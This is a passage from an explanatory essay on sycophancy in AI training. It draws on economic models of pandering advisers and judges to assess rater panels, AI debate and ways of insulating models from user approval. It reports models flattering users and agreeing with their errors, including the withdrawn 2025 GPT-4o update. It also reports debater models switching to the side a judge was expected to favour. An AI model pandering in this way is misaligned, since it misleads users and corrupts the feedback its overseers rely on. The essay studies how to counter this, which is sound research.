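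None of these studies tested whether judges share a preference for agreeing with users, and the effective number may not reveal such a preference. Suppose every question in a test were like the opening example, in which each of five raters independently prefers the falsehood 70% of the time. Their errors would be uncorrelated, so the effective number would be five, but the majority would be wrong 84% of the time. To find a shared bias, a developer has to look at the direction of the judges' errors as well as their correlation.

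### Choosing raters who disagree

If adding similar judges achieves little, a developer can look for different ones. Hossain and colleagues found that using leading models from different companies rather than the same one made little difference. Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench, a test of general answer quality, and from 2.0 to 3.1 on a safety test.

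More independent panels did not always make better decisions. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On the safety test, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% to the other panel's 68.0%. Weak judges seem to be most useful where the strong ones often make mistakes.

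The nearest evidence about human raters comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found a weak preference for agreeable answers in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. But the dataset also differs from the others in its questions and instructions, so the variety of raters may not be why the preference was weak.

A developer could go further by asking raters about a disputed claim before they see any answers, then selecting equal numbers from each side. If the raters judge by their own beliefs and both sides feel equally strongly, the reward gap disappears, and even a small chance of checking the truth is enough to favour the correct answer.

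But balancing the pool also discards what the raters know. If 90% of them correctly believe that a treatment is useless, a balanced pool gives the false claim an even chance. The method therefore works best on questions where the developer has little reason to trust the majority and can check at least some of the answers. The developer must also know in advance which beliefs matter, and may share a misconception without realising that anyone disputes it.

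### Scoring raters without known answers

Peer prediction is a way to reward raters for honesty when nobody knows the right answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a well-known version in 2005. It uses each rater's report to predict another rater's, then pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction was.

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and each rater's private impression of it is right 80% of the time. A rater with a good impression should think there is a 68% chance that a colleague has one too. The system predicts a 68% chance that her colleague will report "good" if she reports "good", and a 32% chance if she reports "bad". Under the quadratic scoring rule described earlier, her expected score is about 0.78 for an honest report and 0.65 for a dishonest one, as long as her colleague is honest.

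The method fails when raters share a bias. If they all call an answer good whenever it agrees with the user, each scores about 0.90, which is more than any of them could expect from rating honestly. They can do this without conspiring because they all see the user's opinion. Raters who sincerely hold the same misconception will also predict each other well. A rater who knows better then scores higher by reporting what her colleagues believe. She is in much the same position as Prendergast's worker, with her colleagues in place of the manager.

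Lukyanov and Salakhov find that publishing the count of leanings can provide some incentive even if the truth never emerges. In large panels, the 1:4:5 ratio becomes 0:0:3. Experts who report against their leanings make each other's reports more credible, because the public can see that the reports don't match the count. This result also holds only when such reports are rare, and they do not claim it would make a whole panel honest.

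Hossain and colleagues instead recommend collecting a small set of examples with trusted answers and using it to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They also used such examples to choose among voting methods, including some designed to correct for shared errors. On eight sets of factual questions, this led them to choose a simple majority vote every time.

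## Setting advisers against each other in debate

Adding raters does not help when they all share a misconception, because none of them gains by pointing it out. A rival adviser can gain by doing so. If one adviser flatters the evaluator's mistake, another who is rewarded for beating the first can win by exposing it. An adviser who expects this has less to gain from flattery. Unlike a devil's advocate, who objects because someone told him to, the rival is rewarded only if he persuades the evaluator.

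### Partisans who gather evidence

To expose a mistake, someone has to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may gather evidence that one neutral investigator has no motive to gather. In their model, the evaluator who makes the decision can tie an investigator's pay to that decision, but not to how hard the investigator looked.

This invented example follows their argument. A city can build a road, a railway or neither. Looking for evidence in favour of one project costs an investigator 1 and succeeds half the time. The city builds a project if it has evidence for that project alone. Evidence for both cancels out, so the city builds neither, as it does when it has no evidence.

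The city cannot sensibly reward a neutral investigator for a decision to do neither project, because he could bring that about by investigating nothing. Suppose it pays him a bonus for any decision to build. If he investigates one project, he earns the bonus half the time. If he investigates both, he still earns it only half the time, because the other half he finds evidence for both or for neither, and gets no bonus. The second investigation costs him 1 and gains him nothing, so he won't do it, however large the bonus.

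Now suppose one advocate earns 4 if the city builds the road, and another earns 4 if it builds the railway. Each wins a quarter of the time, when he finds evidence and his rival does not, so he earns 1 on average, which covers his costs. The city gets both investigations for exactly what they cost. If each search succeeded only a quarter of the time, a neutral investigator would look into both projects for a bonus of 8, but the city would pay him 3 on average for work that cost him 2.

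The argument depends on what the evaluator can pay for. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extends it to contracts that pay advisers for the information itself, and finds that partisan advisers cost less to hire than impartial ones.

A model that is rewarded for a user's approval is in much the same position as an investigator who has already found evidence for one side. Searching for evidence on the other side can only lose it the reward. An opposing model has a reason to look for that evidence. But an advocate who finds evidence against his own side has no reason to disclose it, so the evaluator depends on the rival finding it too.

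### Experts whose claims cannot be checked

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, consider experts who know all the facts but want to pull the decision in their own direction. An expert consulted alone withholds a lot of what he knows. Adding a second expert always helps if his bias is in the opposite direction, but never if it is in the same direction. Opposed experts still hold some information back if they speak in turn, but they may reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

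The result about experts biased in the same direction matters for AI, because two models trained to please the same judge share a bias. A second model is useful only if something sets it against the first. Krishna and Morgan's 1999 working paper adds that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value", and a debater trained only to win seems like an extremist. However, the experts in this theory can only make assertions, while a debater can also point to something the judge can check.

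Without such checks, advice can go wrong even when the adviser and the decision-maker rank the options the same way. Che and colleagues give a numerical example of the pandering described in the first section. Project 1 is worth either 1 or 7, and project 2 is worth either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the values. Rejecting both projects is worth 5.2 to the decision-maker and nothing to the adviser.

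If the adviser always recommended the better project, she would know that project 1 was worth 7 whenever he recommended it. When he recommended project 2, she would know only that it was worth 5 on average, so she would reject it. He therefore has a reason to recommend project 1 even when it is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4. In equilibrium he does this a third of the time. She always accepts project 1 when he recommends it, but accepts project 2 only a quarter of the time.

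She gets 5.75 on average. If rejecting both projects were worth 5 or less to her, he would recommend honestly and she would get 6, so having a better alternative leaves her worse off. He also panders towards the project with the lower average value (4, compared with 5 for project 2). He is drawn to the project that will look better once he has recommended it, which may not be the one she rates more highly beforehand.

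Che and colleagues find that the decision-maker can reduce but not eliminate this pandering by committing in advance to how she will respond. She would do better to let the adviser choose. A rival adviser would solve her problem if he could prove what each project was worth, but she would learn nothing from one who insisted on project 2 whatever its value. Opposition therefore helps to the extent that the evaluator can verify what the two sides say.

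### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models through a contest with five steps:

1. The developer gives two models the same question.
2. Each model states an answer, or the developer assigns each one a side.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and chooses the winner.
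5. The winner earns the reward. The game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one model hurts the other.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement rebuts the one before it, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of weighing every fact about both places. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali is better than Alaska.

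The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. To save time, a reward model can replace the human judge in most training debates. After training, the judge can use a model's answer without running a debate.

It matters whether the models choose their answers. Irving and colleagues let them choose, even if both give the same answer, so that the developer does not deliberately train a model to deceive. But suppose the judge believes a falsehood, and a debater defending the truth has probability s of beating one defending the falsehood. When both give the same answer, each wins half the time. The table shows a debater's chance of winning.

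| Debater's answer | Rival gives the truth | Rival gives the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | s |
| Falsehood | 1 − s | 50% |

Whatever the rival does, arguing for the falsehood changes a debater's chance of winning by 50% − s. If s is above 50%, the change is negative and honesty is the better strategy. If s is below 50%, both debaters do best to repeat the judge's mistake, and she never hears the case against it. They are then like Krishna and Morgan's two experts with the same bias. At s = 40%, the reward gap g is 0.1, so by the earlier g ÷ (1 + g) rule the developer would have to check more than 9% of answers to make honesty the better strategy.

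Assigning debaters opposite sides guarantees that the judge hears the truth from one of them. In training, it also rewards a model for defending falsehoods well whenever it is assigned the wrong side.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. Suppose the judge can carry out only computations of manageable length. Alone, she can answer the questions in a class called P. If one model proposes a solution for her to check, she can answer those in NP, which is probably a larger class. If two models debate as well as possible, she can answer all those in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

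Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. With that test and some addition, the judge has caught an error in a count she could never have done herself.

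An experiment with images of handwritten digits gave the idea some early support. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. For these results, the lying player had to choose a wrong digit in advance. A liar that could adapt its lie during the game did much better. The judge had no prior opinion for a player to flatter, so the experiment did not test pandering.

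### Mistakes that neither debater can find

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras describe games in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with limited computing time.

A harder problem is that a dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. For example, quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A debater can still insist that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it may take more computing power than either debater has. If only one is false and he picks a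 range at random, he has a 1% chance of catching her. The judge cannot simply distrust such arguments, because a sound one could look the same.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has the second debater state how probable he thinks each step is, instead of finding the false one. The first debater must then show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she does not know where the flaw is either, she cannot tell which probability to attack. The method works only for arguments whose conclusions are not changed by very small errors in these probabilities.

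Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the amount a judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation being debated. One debater writes out every step and the other names a wrong step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find that step and three more to check it.

This proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not deal with flaws that nobody can find. It also assumes that the judge checks the final step correctly. If her misconception is about that step, reading so little of the argument does not help her. A debater who wanted to exploit the misconception would try to steer the argument there.

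### Comparisons with a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters see a text that was hidden from the judges, who did better with debate than with a consultant. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found similar results that year, and also tried letting a debater choose its side.

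These comparisons suit questions where the debaters know something the judge does not. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the developer typically makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good model allowed to choose its answer would usually choose the right one. Debate's advantage over an ordinary assistant could therefore be smaller than its advantage over a consultant.

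### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 68 judges so that half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. Each judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less than surgical ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the truth half the time. After three rounds, they judged the claims again.

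Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. Debate ended 15.2 percentage points ahead among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. The two groups had started with similar accuracy, so a person's general outlook was a poor guide to whether she was wrong about a particular claim. Her confidence in her first answer is a better guide.

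| Initial confidence | Wrong judges corrected by debate | Wrong judges corrected by consultancy | Right judges misled by debate | Right judges misled by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| 70–100% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Only the differences in the last two columns are statistically significant. Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from being misled, but pandering is a problem when the judge is wrong. When judges started out confident in the wrong answer, the debater arguing for the truth won a third of the time.

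If the models had been free to choose their answers and had known they faced such a judge, each could have raised its chance of winning by 17 percentage points by defending the judge's mistake. The developer would need to check more than 14% of these answers to remove that incentive. A majority vote of similar judges would make the problem worse, as it does with raters.

Debate may still be an improvement on a single adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who started out wrong, consultants who defended the mistake kept 91% on their side, and consultants who defended the truth won over 78%. An adviser who wanted to win would therefore gain 13 percentage points by pandering. In debates, the truth won 43% of the time with such judges, so pandering would gain a debater 7 points. On these figures, debate roughly halved the reward for pandering. The figures come from only 83 consultancies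 and 83 debates, and the debaters did not choose their sides.

A debater that cannot tell whether the judge is mistaken is more likely to win by defending the truth, which won 70% of the time across all the debates. Debate therefore works better when the developer also hides the judge's opinion from the debaters.

Irving and colleagues had already asked whether people might believe whatever they want to hear. Besides majority votes, they suggested giving more weight to people who judge well, instructing judges to think about what is known instead of what they believe, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably.

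### Debaters who know the judge's opinion

Carro and colleagues tested whether models would argue for the judge's view over their own when given the choice. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Before each debate, they described the judge to the model as someone likely to hold the opposite view, then let the model choose which side to defend. When one model put duty ahead of retribution, for example, they told it that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

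All four models often abandoned their own view for the one they could expect the judge to hold. They rarely changed sides without a description of the judge. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage them from changing sides. With an opponent, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so less often, but the two OpenAI models did so more often.

The experiment shows what the models chose but not whether the choice helped them, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the vindictive character. The questions also had no right answers, so a model that deferred to the judge was not necessarily defending a falsehood.

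Other results from the same experiment suggest that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influence its verdict. In debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued or which side each took. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's prior beliefs, though one side may sometimes have had the better case. The judge also favoured whichever debater spoke second, who could answer the other's latest argument and have the last word. A developer can avoid that bias by having both debaters write each round at the same time.

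The models won more often when they defended what they had said they believed, which gives some support to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards these qualities could therefore favour the debater who believes its case less.

AI judges may also defer too readily to the debaters. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studies this by giving a judge model one of eight instructions, which range from insisting on correct answers to being openly sycophantic.

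### How far human judges can resist persuasion

A confident judge can still be persuaded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. They raised their partners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. Among partners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

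The result suggests both a benefit and a risk of debate, since a model defending the truth could correct a judge's misconception, but one defending a falsehood could also persuade a judge to abandon a correct belief. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, consultants who were wrong talked 61% of mainstream judges out of a correct answer.

People seem to have been persuaded by the number of factual claims rather than their accuracy. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. People hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

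Each of these conversations had only one persuader, so nobody was there to point out the false claims. An opponent in a debate can do that and has a reason to, but may not have space to answer 37 claims. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that a debater should win by refuting any one of the other's points. They admit that a judge may find this rule unnatural, and may still believe a debater's convincing point after that debater has misled her on another.

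Limits on length look more promising. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI models write at human speed, in messages of about 50 words, the models made about 12 claims per conversation and were no more persuasive than the elite debaters were after coaching. An opponent has a better chance of answering 12 claims than 37. But shorter messages do not help a judge spot a false claim that the opponent misses.

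The timing of the verdict may matter too. Five to ten months after the AI conversations, their effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge in a debate gives her verdict immediately, when persuasion is strongest, and that verdict determines the reward. A developer could ask some judges again after a delay, but it is unclear whether this would favor accurate claims, because the follow-up did not test whether their effects lasted longer than those of inaccurate ones.

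### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used models that were already trained and did not reward them for winning. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to win debates against copies of themselves, and reported that judges became more accurate. This suggests that training can help the truthful side more than it helps the other, at least on the questions they used.

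Whether that holds for a judge's misconceptions depends on how training changes s, the probability that a true answer beats a false one the judge believes. Practice makes a model better both at exposing errors and at finding out what its judge will accept. A reward model that replaces the judge can learn her misconceptions, just as it learns raters' biases.

As training goes on, a developer can measure how often a debater defending the correct answer persuades a judge who started out wrong. This requires questions with known answers, judges who have already answered them incorrectly, and assigned sides, so that one debater always defends the correct answer. If that debater wins most of the debates, the developer has some reason to let the models choose their own answers on similar questions. If that debater loses most of them, continued training with free choice would teach the models to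 agree with the judge.

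## Insulating the adviser from approval

In a debate, the judge's opinion still decides which model earns the reward, whereas insulation removes the evaluator's opinion from the reward. A court judge with life tenure keeps her job however unpopular her rulings are, and a worker on a fixed salary earns the same whether or not his boss likes his report. Neither has anything to gain by pandering, so their behavior depends on their own aims and how hard they choose to work.

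### Judges, politicians and referendums

Maskin and Tirole compare three ways for a public to make two decisions in a row. It can vote on each one directly, leave both to a politician who faces re-election after the first, or appoint a "judge", the paper's term for any official whom voters cannot remove. As before, the popular action is right with probability p, an official shares the public's aims with probability π, and staying in office is worth δ times as much to her as choosing the action she prefers. This time, voters do not learn before the election whether the first decision was right.

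If δ is above 1, the politician panders in her first term and follows her own preference in her second. With one point for each right decision, the public can expect these totals:

| Who decides | Expected total | If p = 0.7 and π = 0.8 | If p = 0.8 and π = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 2p | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| A politician | p + π | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A judge | 2π | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In her first term the politician follows public opinion, as a referendum would, and in her second she does what a judge would do. Her total is therefore always halfway between the other two, so she is never the best choice. The public should prefer a judge when officials' aims are a better guide than popular opinion, which is most likely on technical questions.

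Technical questions also take work to answer, which adds to the case for a judge. A politician who would lose office by acting on a finding has little reason to look for it, as in the earlier example of officials who commission polls.

When the public appoints a judge, it loses the chance to screen officials by their actions. If δ is below 1, a politician follows her own preference even though she may lose her job for it, so voters learn about her from what she does. With p = 0.7 and π = 0.8, a politician who chooses the popular action has a 90% chance of sharing the public's aims, and one who chooses the unpopular action has a 63% chance. A new politician would have an 80% chance, so voters keep the first and replace the second. This screening raises the total from 1.60 with a judge to 1.66. The public also loses discipline, which raised the total to 1.8 in the earlier example where voters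 were likely enough to learn the truth in time.

Officials care more about getting their way on decisions they will be remembered for, such as whether to go to war, so they are less tempted to pander on them. Maskin and Tirole therefore prefer to give those decisions to politicians rather than judges.

Partial insulation can preserve some of the screening. A politician follows her own preference as long as the popular action raises her chance of re-election by no more than 1/δ. At δ = 3, voters could re-elect her one time in three if she takes the popular action and never if she doesn't. The total would be about 1.62, slightly better than a judge's. Maskin and Tirole note that this requires a binding rule, because voters would not otherwise leave the result to chance. An AI developer can easily write such a rule by giving users' ratings a small fixed weight in the reward.

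### Harm to people who have no vote

Insulation can also protect people whom the evaluator ignores. In another version of the model, the majority knows what it wants, but its choice may badly harm a minority. Some officials side with the majority, some with the minority, and some weigh both.

Suppose the majority's choice has a 60% chance of bringing society a net gain of 1 and a 40% chance of a net loss of 3, while blocking it has no effect. A referendum always approves it, for an average loss of 0.6. If 30% of judges always side with the majority, 20% always side with the minority and 50% weigh the interests of both, the average gain from leaving the decision to a judge is 0.12. But if the chance of a net gain is 95%, the referendum does better, with an average gain of 0.8 against 0.7 for the judge. Maskin and Tirole see the US Constitution as a way to sort such cases, since it sends disputes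 about guaranteed rights to judges and leaves most other matters to politicians.

Users' ratings also leave out the interests of other people affected by the answer. A landlord who wants help writing a misleading reference for a bad tenant may rate the result highly, and the next landlord has no say. Checking the facts would not help, because the user already knows the reference is misleading.

A judge who turns out to have the wrong aims is hard to remove. If the chance that a judge has the right aims, π, is 0.8 and one judge makes both decisions, the public has a 20% chance of getting both wrong. With a new judge for each decision, that chance falls to 4%, although the expected number of right decisions stays at 1.6. Maskin and Tirole conclude that a risk-averse public should prefer shorter terms, until the drawbacks of changing officials outweigh the benefit. They would also give judges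 less discretion than politicians, because a politician's decisions at least help voters decide whether to keep her. The risk is more concentrated in AI, where one model with a bad habit may advise millions of people until the developer replaces it.

### Flat pay and effort

The equivalent remedy inside a firm is to stop paying for performance. Prendergast finds that some firms should do this to keep their workers honest, but a worker on flat pay also loses his reason to work hard.

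The worked example from the first section can show when the exchange is worthwhile. With a bonus, the worker investigated thoroughly but slanted his report, and the manager's final estimate had an error variance of 0.83. Suppose that on flat pay he honestly reports his best estimate but investigates less thoroughly, so the error variance of his signal rises above the original 1.

| Error variance of his signal on flat pay | Error variance of the manager's final estimate |
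|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.89 |

Flat pay is better than the bonus until the adviser's signal becomes almost three times as noisy. If he had no hint of the manager's opinion, the bonus would do no harm and flat pay would only make him lazier. Flat pay therefore suits workplaces where everyone knows what the manager thinks.

Firms may also weaken the link between pay and performance because supervisors have favourites. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, expect firms to respond with flatter pay and bureaucratic rules for handing out rewards, even though such rules sometimes reward the wrong person. A firm could instead monitor its supervisors directly, but one drawback is that this can create yes-men.

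Maskin and Tirole's judge works harder when she is insulated from approval, because she cares about the decision and is now free to act on what she learns. Prendergast's worker puts in less effort, since only the bonus made him work. Removing approval from the reward therefore improves advice only if the adviser has some other reason to get it right.

### Contracts that reward both effort and honesty

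Ewerhart and Schmitz argue that a firm can get both effort and honesty. Under the best contracts, which they call "integrity contracts", the firm achieves the first best, the outcome it could reach if information and effort were not hidden from it.

A scheme invented for the worked example, not taken from their paper, suggests how this might be possible. The worker's signal was 10 and his hint was 4, and he did best to report 6 because that was his best forecast of the manager's view. The manager could ask him for both numbers, calculate the forecast herself and pay him according to how close it came to her view. He would no longer have to slant his signal, because her formula would already combine it with the hint. He would still have a reason to investigate, since the forecast's error variance would be 0.67 with a proper signal and 1 with only the hint. The manager would get the undistorted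 10, which would reduce the error variance of her final estimate to 0.50.

This scheme makes strong assumptions. The manager has to know how reliable the signal and the hint are, or her formula will give them the wrong weights. She also has to state her own view honestly, even when lying would save her the bonus. The worker could falsely claim a signal of 6 and a hint of 6 and get the same pay, because the forecast would be the same. He has no reason to lie, but even a slight wish to hide his findings could lead him to do so.

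### Elected and appointed judges

American states choose judges in many different ways, which lets researchers study insulation in practice (reviewed in Gordon 2024). Of roughly 10,000 state judges, 87% face voters at some point in office. Some run against opponents, while others face retention elections, in which voters only decide whether to keep them.

States are hard to compare because they rarely change how they select and retain judges, and they differ in many other respects. One study of state supreme courts found that justices' decisions on death sentences tracked public opinion in states where they faced partisan elections or needed politicians to reappoint them. It found no such relationship in states with nonpartisan or retention elections. But justices in those states were generally more willing to uphold death sentences, so a court that follows public opinion less is not necessarily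 more lenient.

Trial courts provide better tests because most assign criminal cases to judges at random, and some states select judges by more than one method.

| State | What researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Sentences at different distances from a judge's retention election | Judges became harsher as the election approached, especially in conservative districts |
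| Kansas | Similar cases in districts with partisan elections and districts with retention elections | Judges in partisan districts gave harsher sentences |
| North Carolina | The same judges before and after a 1996 reform replaced statewide elections with local ones | Judges became relatively more lenient in liberal districts and harsher in conservative ones |
| California | Sentences before and after the announcement of a campaign to remove another judge for leniency | Average sentences rose by about 30% |

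The Kansas judges differed little at the start of their terms. The gap opened as elections approached, so it probably comes from the incentive rather than the kind of person each system selects. North Carolina shows the clearest sign of pandering, because the same judges moved in opposite directions depending on local politics. The researchers who studied Pennsylvania think voters hear more about lenient sentences than harsh ones. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to be harsh, much as an expert who is blamed only for visible failures has a reason to be cautious.

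None of this proves that insulated judges make better decisions. Gordon points out that researchers have no neutral standard for the right sentence, and sentences far from an election may be too light. Another study in Kansas found that the extra punishment near elections fell entirely on Black defendants, which is harder to excuse.

Gordon thinks the argument against elections is strongest for trial courts, where cases are routine. State supreme courts more often decide questions the law leaves open, and their answers affect many people, so the public has a better claim to influence them. The same distinction applies to advice. Insulating an adviser makes sense when a question has an answer the evaluator may get wrong, but less sense when the question is what the evaluator wants.

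### Rewards after retirement

The American Bar Association has proposed that state judges serve one long, nonrenewable term. India's Supreme Court comes close. Its judges must retire at 65, and since the mid-1990s the court itself has chosen new members. But the constitution bars retired judges from practising law in Indian courts, and the central government is the largest employer of former Supreme Court judges.

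*Jobs for Justice(s)* (Aney, Dam and Ko, 2021) examines whether the prospect of these jobs affects rulings. It uses cases from 1999 to 2014 in which the government was a party. Law students read each judgment and recorded who won. The study counts a case as important to the government if the Attorney General or Solicitor General argued it.

Two features of the court make the comparison convincing. A computer assigns ordinary cases to pairs of judges at random, so the government cannot steer an important case to a friendly judge. Judges' birthdays determine how long before an election they retire. Former judges who get a government job wait a little over a year for it on average. A judge who retires at least a year before an election can therefore hope for a reward from the government he has pleased, but if he retires just before one, that government may lose power before it can reward him.

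Aney, Dam and Ko calculated how much more often judges with time to collect a reward sided with the government in important cases than in ordinary ones. They then subtracted the same difference for judges who retired shortly before an election. In their 2017 draft, five versions of the calculation put the effect at 18 to 25 percentage points, although two were not significant at the usual 5% level. The effect grew by at least 10 points when they used only cases from the last government each judge served under, where his expectations about earlier elections could not matter.

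The draft also reports that judges who had favoured the government more often in important cases were more likely to get prestigious jobs. This is only a correlation, and the researchers stress that their statistics cannot show that any particular judge or ruling was corrupt. Such appointments continued after the study period. *Active after Sunset* describes how Ranjan Gogoi, who retired as chief justice in November 2019, entered the upper house of parliament a few months later at the government's invitation, though that sequence is not evidence about his rulings.

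Secure tenure did not insulate these judges, because someone with an interest in their decisions still controlled what happened to them after they left the bench. Many countries make former public servants wait before taking certain jobs, but these rules seldom cover judges.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In AI, the nearest thing to an electorate is the millions of users who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Relying too heavily on their ratings can lead a model to pander, as OpenAI found in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

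OpenAI already had a written standard, the Model Spec, for how its models should behave. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, explains that the company used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply those principles. This was like giving a judge a constitution and letting voters decide whether she had followed it. The company concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback in this update.

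Willison (2025), a software developer who found that first statement "relatively thin", compares OpenAI's longer account to a good engineering report on a system failure. He notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already received five major updates. Each update involved several kinds of training, including supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers before any training with rewards.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes plans to change the company's training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, strengthen the safeguards for honesty, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last measure still relies on the user's judgment, but collects it later. That may help when users can eventually see whether the advice worked, as in the experiments with hindsight feedback, but it may do little when flattery itself keeps people coming back.

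Later measurements, such as the August 2026 tests by Botas and colleagues described in the first section, suggest that sycophancy can persist when users assign tasks even after developers have reduced it in conversation. These results cannot show how much insulation contributed, because developers change many parts of training at once.

### Giving users' ratings less weight

A developer can insulate a model partially by mixing ratings with another score:

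reward = w × users' rating + (1 − w) × score from a written standard

Suppose the user has said something false. Users' ratings give agreement a 1-point advantage over correction, and the written standard gives correction a half-point advantage. The combined reward gap is w − 0.5(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is above one third. For a model that agreed 20% of the time before training, the results would be:

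| Weight on users' ratings, w | Reward gap | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 24% | 35% |
| 20% | −0.20 | 17% | 12% |
| 0% | −0.50 | 13% | 5% |

A small change in weight can therefore determine whether training increases or reduces sycophancy, and heavier training magnifies the result either way. The developer does not have to remove ratings completely. At w = 20%, the model can still learn from ratings that people dislike long-winded answers, as long as the written standard does not strongly favor a particular length.

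Ratings also help with screening, since a sudden drop may mean that something has gone wrong that the standard does not cover. Developers can monitor ratings without using them as a reward, just as they can record a model's reasoning without grading it.

The Indian evidence suggests that such a separation could fail if user approval still decides which model is released. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model without any user ratings, and they agree with false claims at rates ranging from 10% to 30%. If users like agreement and the developer releases the version they like best, the public will get the one that agrees 30% of the time.

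The employees who write the standard also have a reason to favour pleasing answers if their bonuses depend on how often people use the product. A company can separate their pay from usage figures. But if it promotes the people whose standards raised usage, they still have a reason to favour pleasing answers, much as a judge who hopes for a government job has a reason to favour the government.

### Training to written principles

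When a developer writes principles and trains a model to follow them, an AI grader usually takes the user's place and picks whichever of two answers follows the principles better. Training then proceeds as it does with human comparisons, but the reward does not depend on any user's approval.

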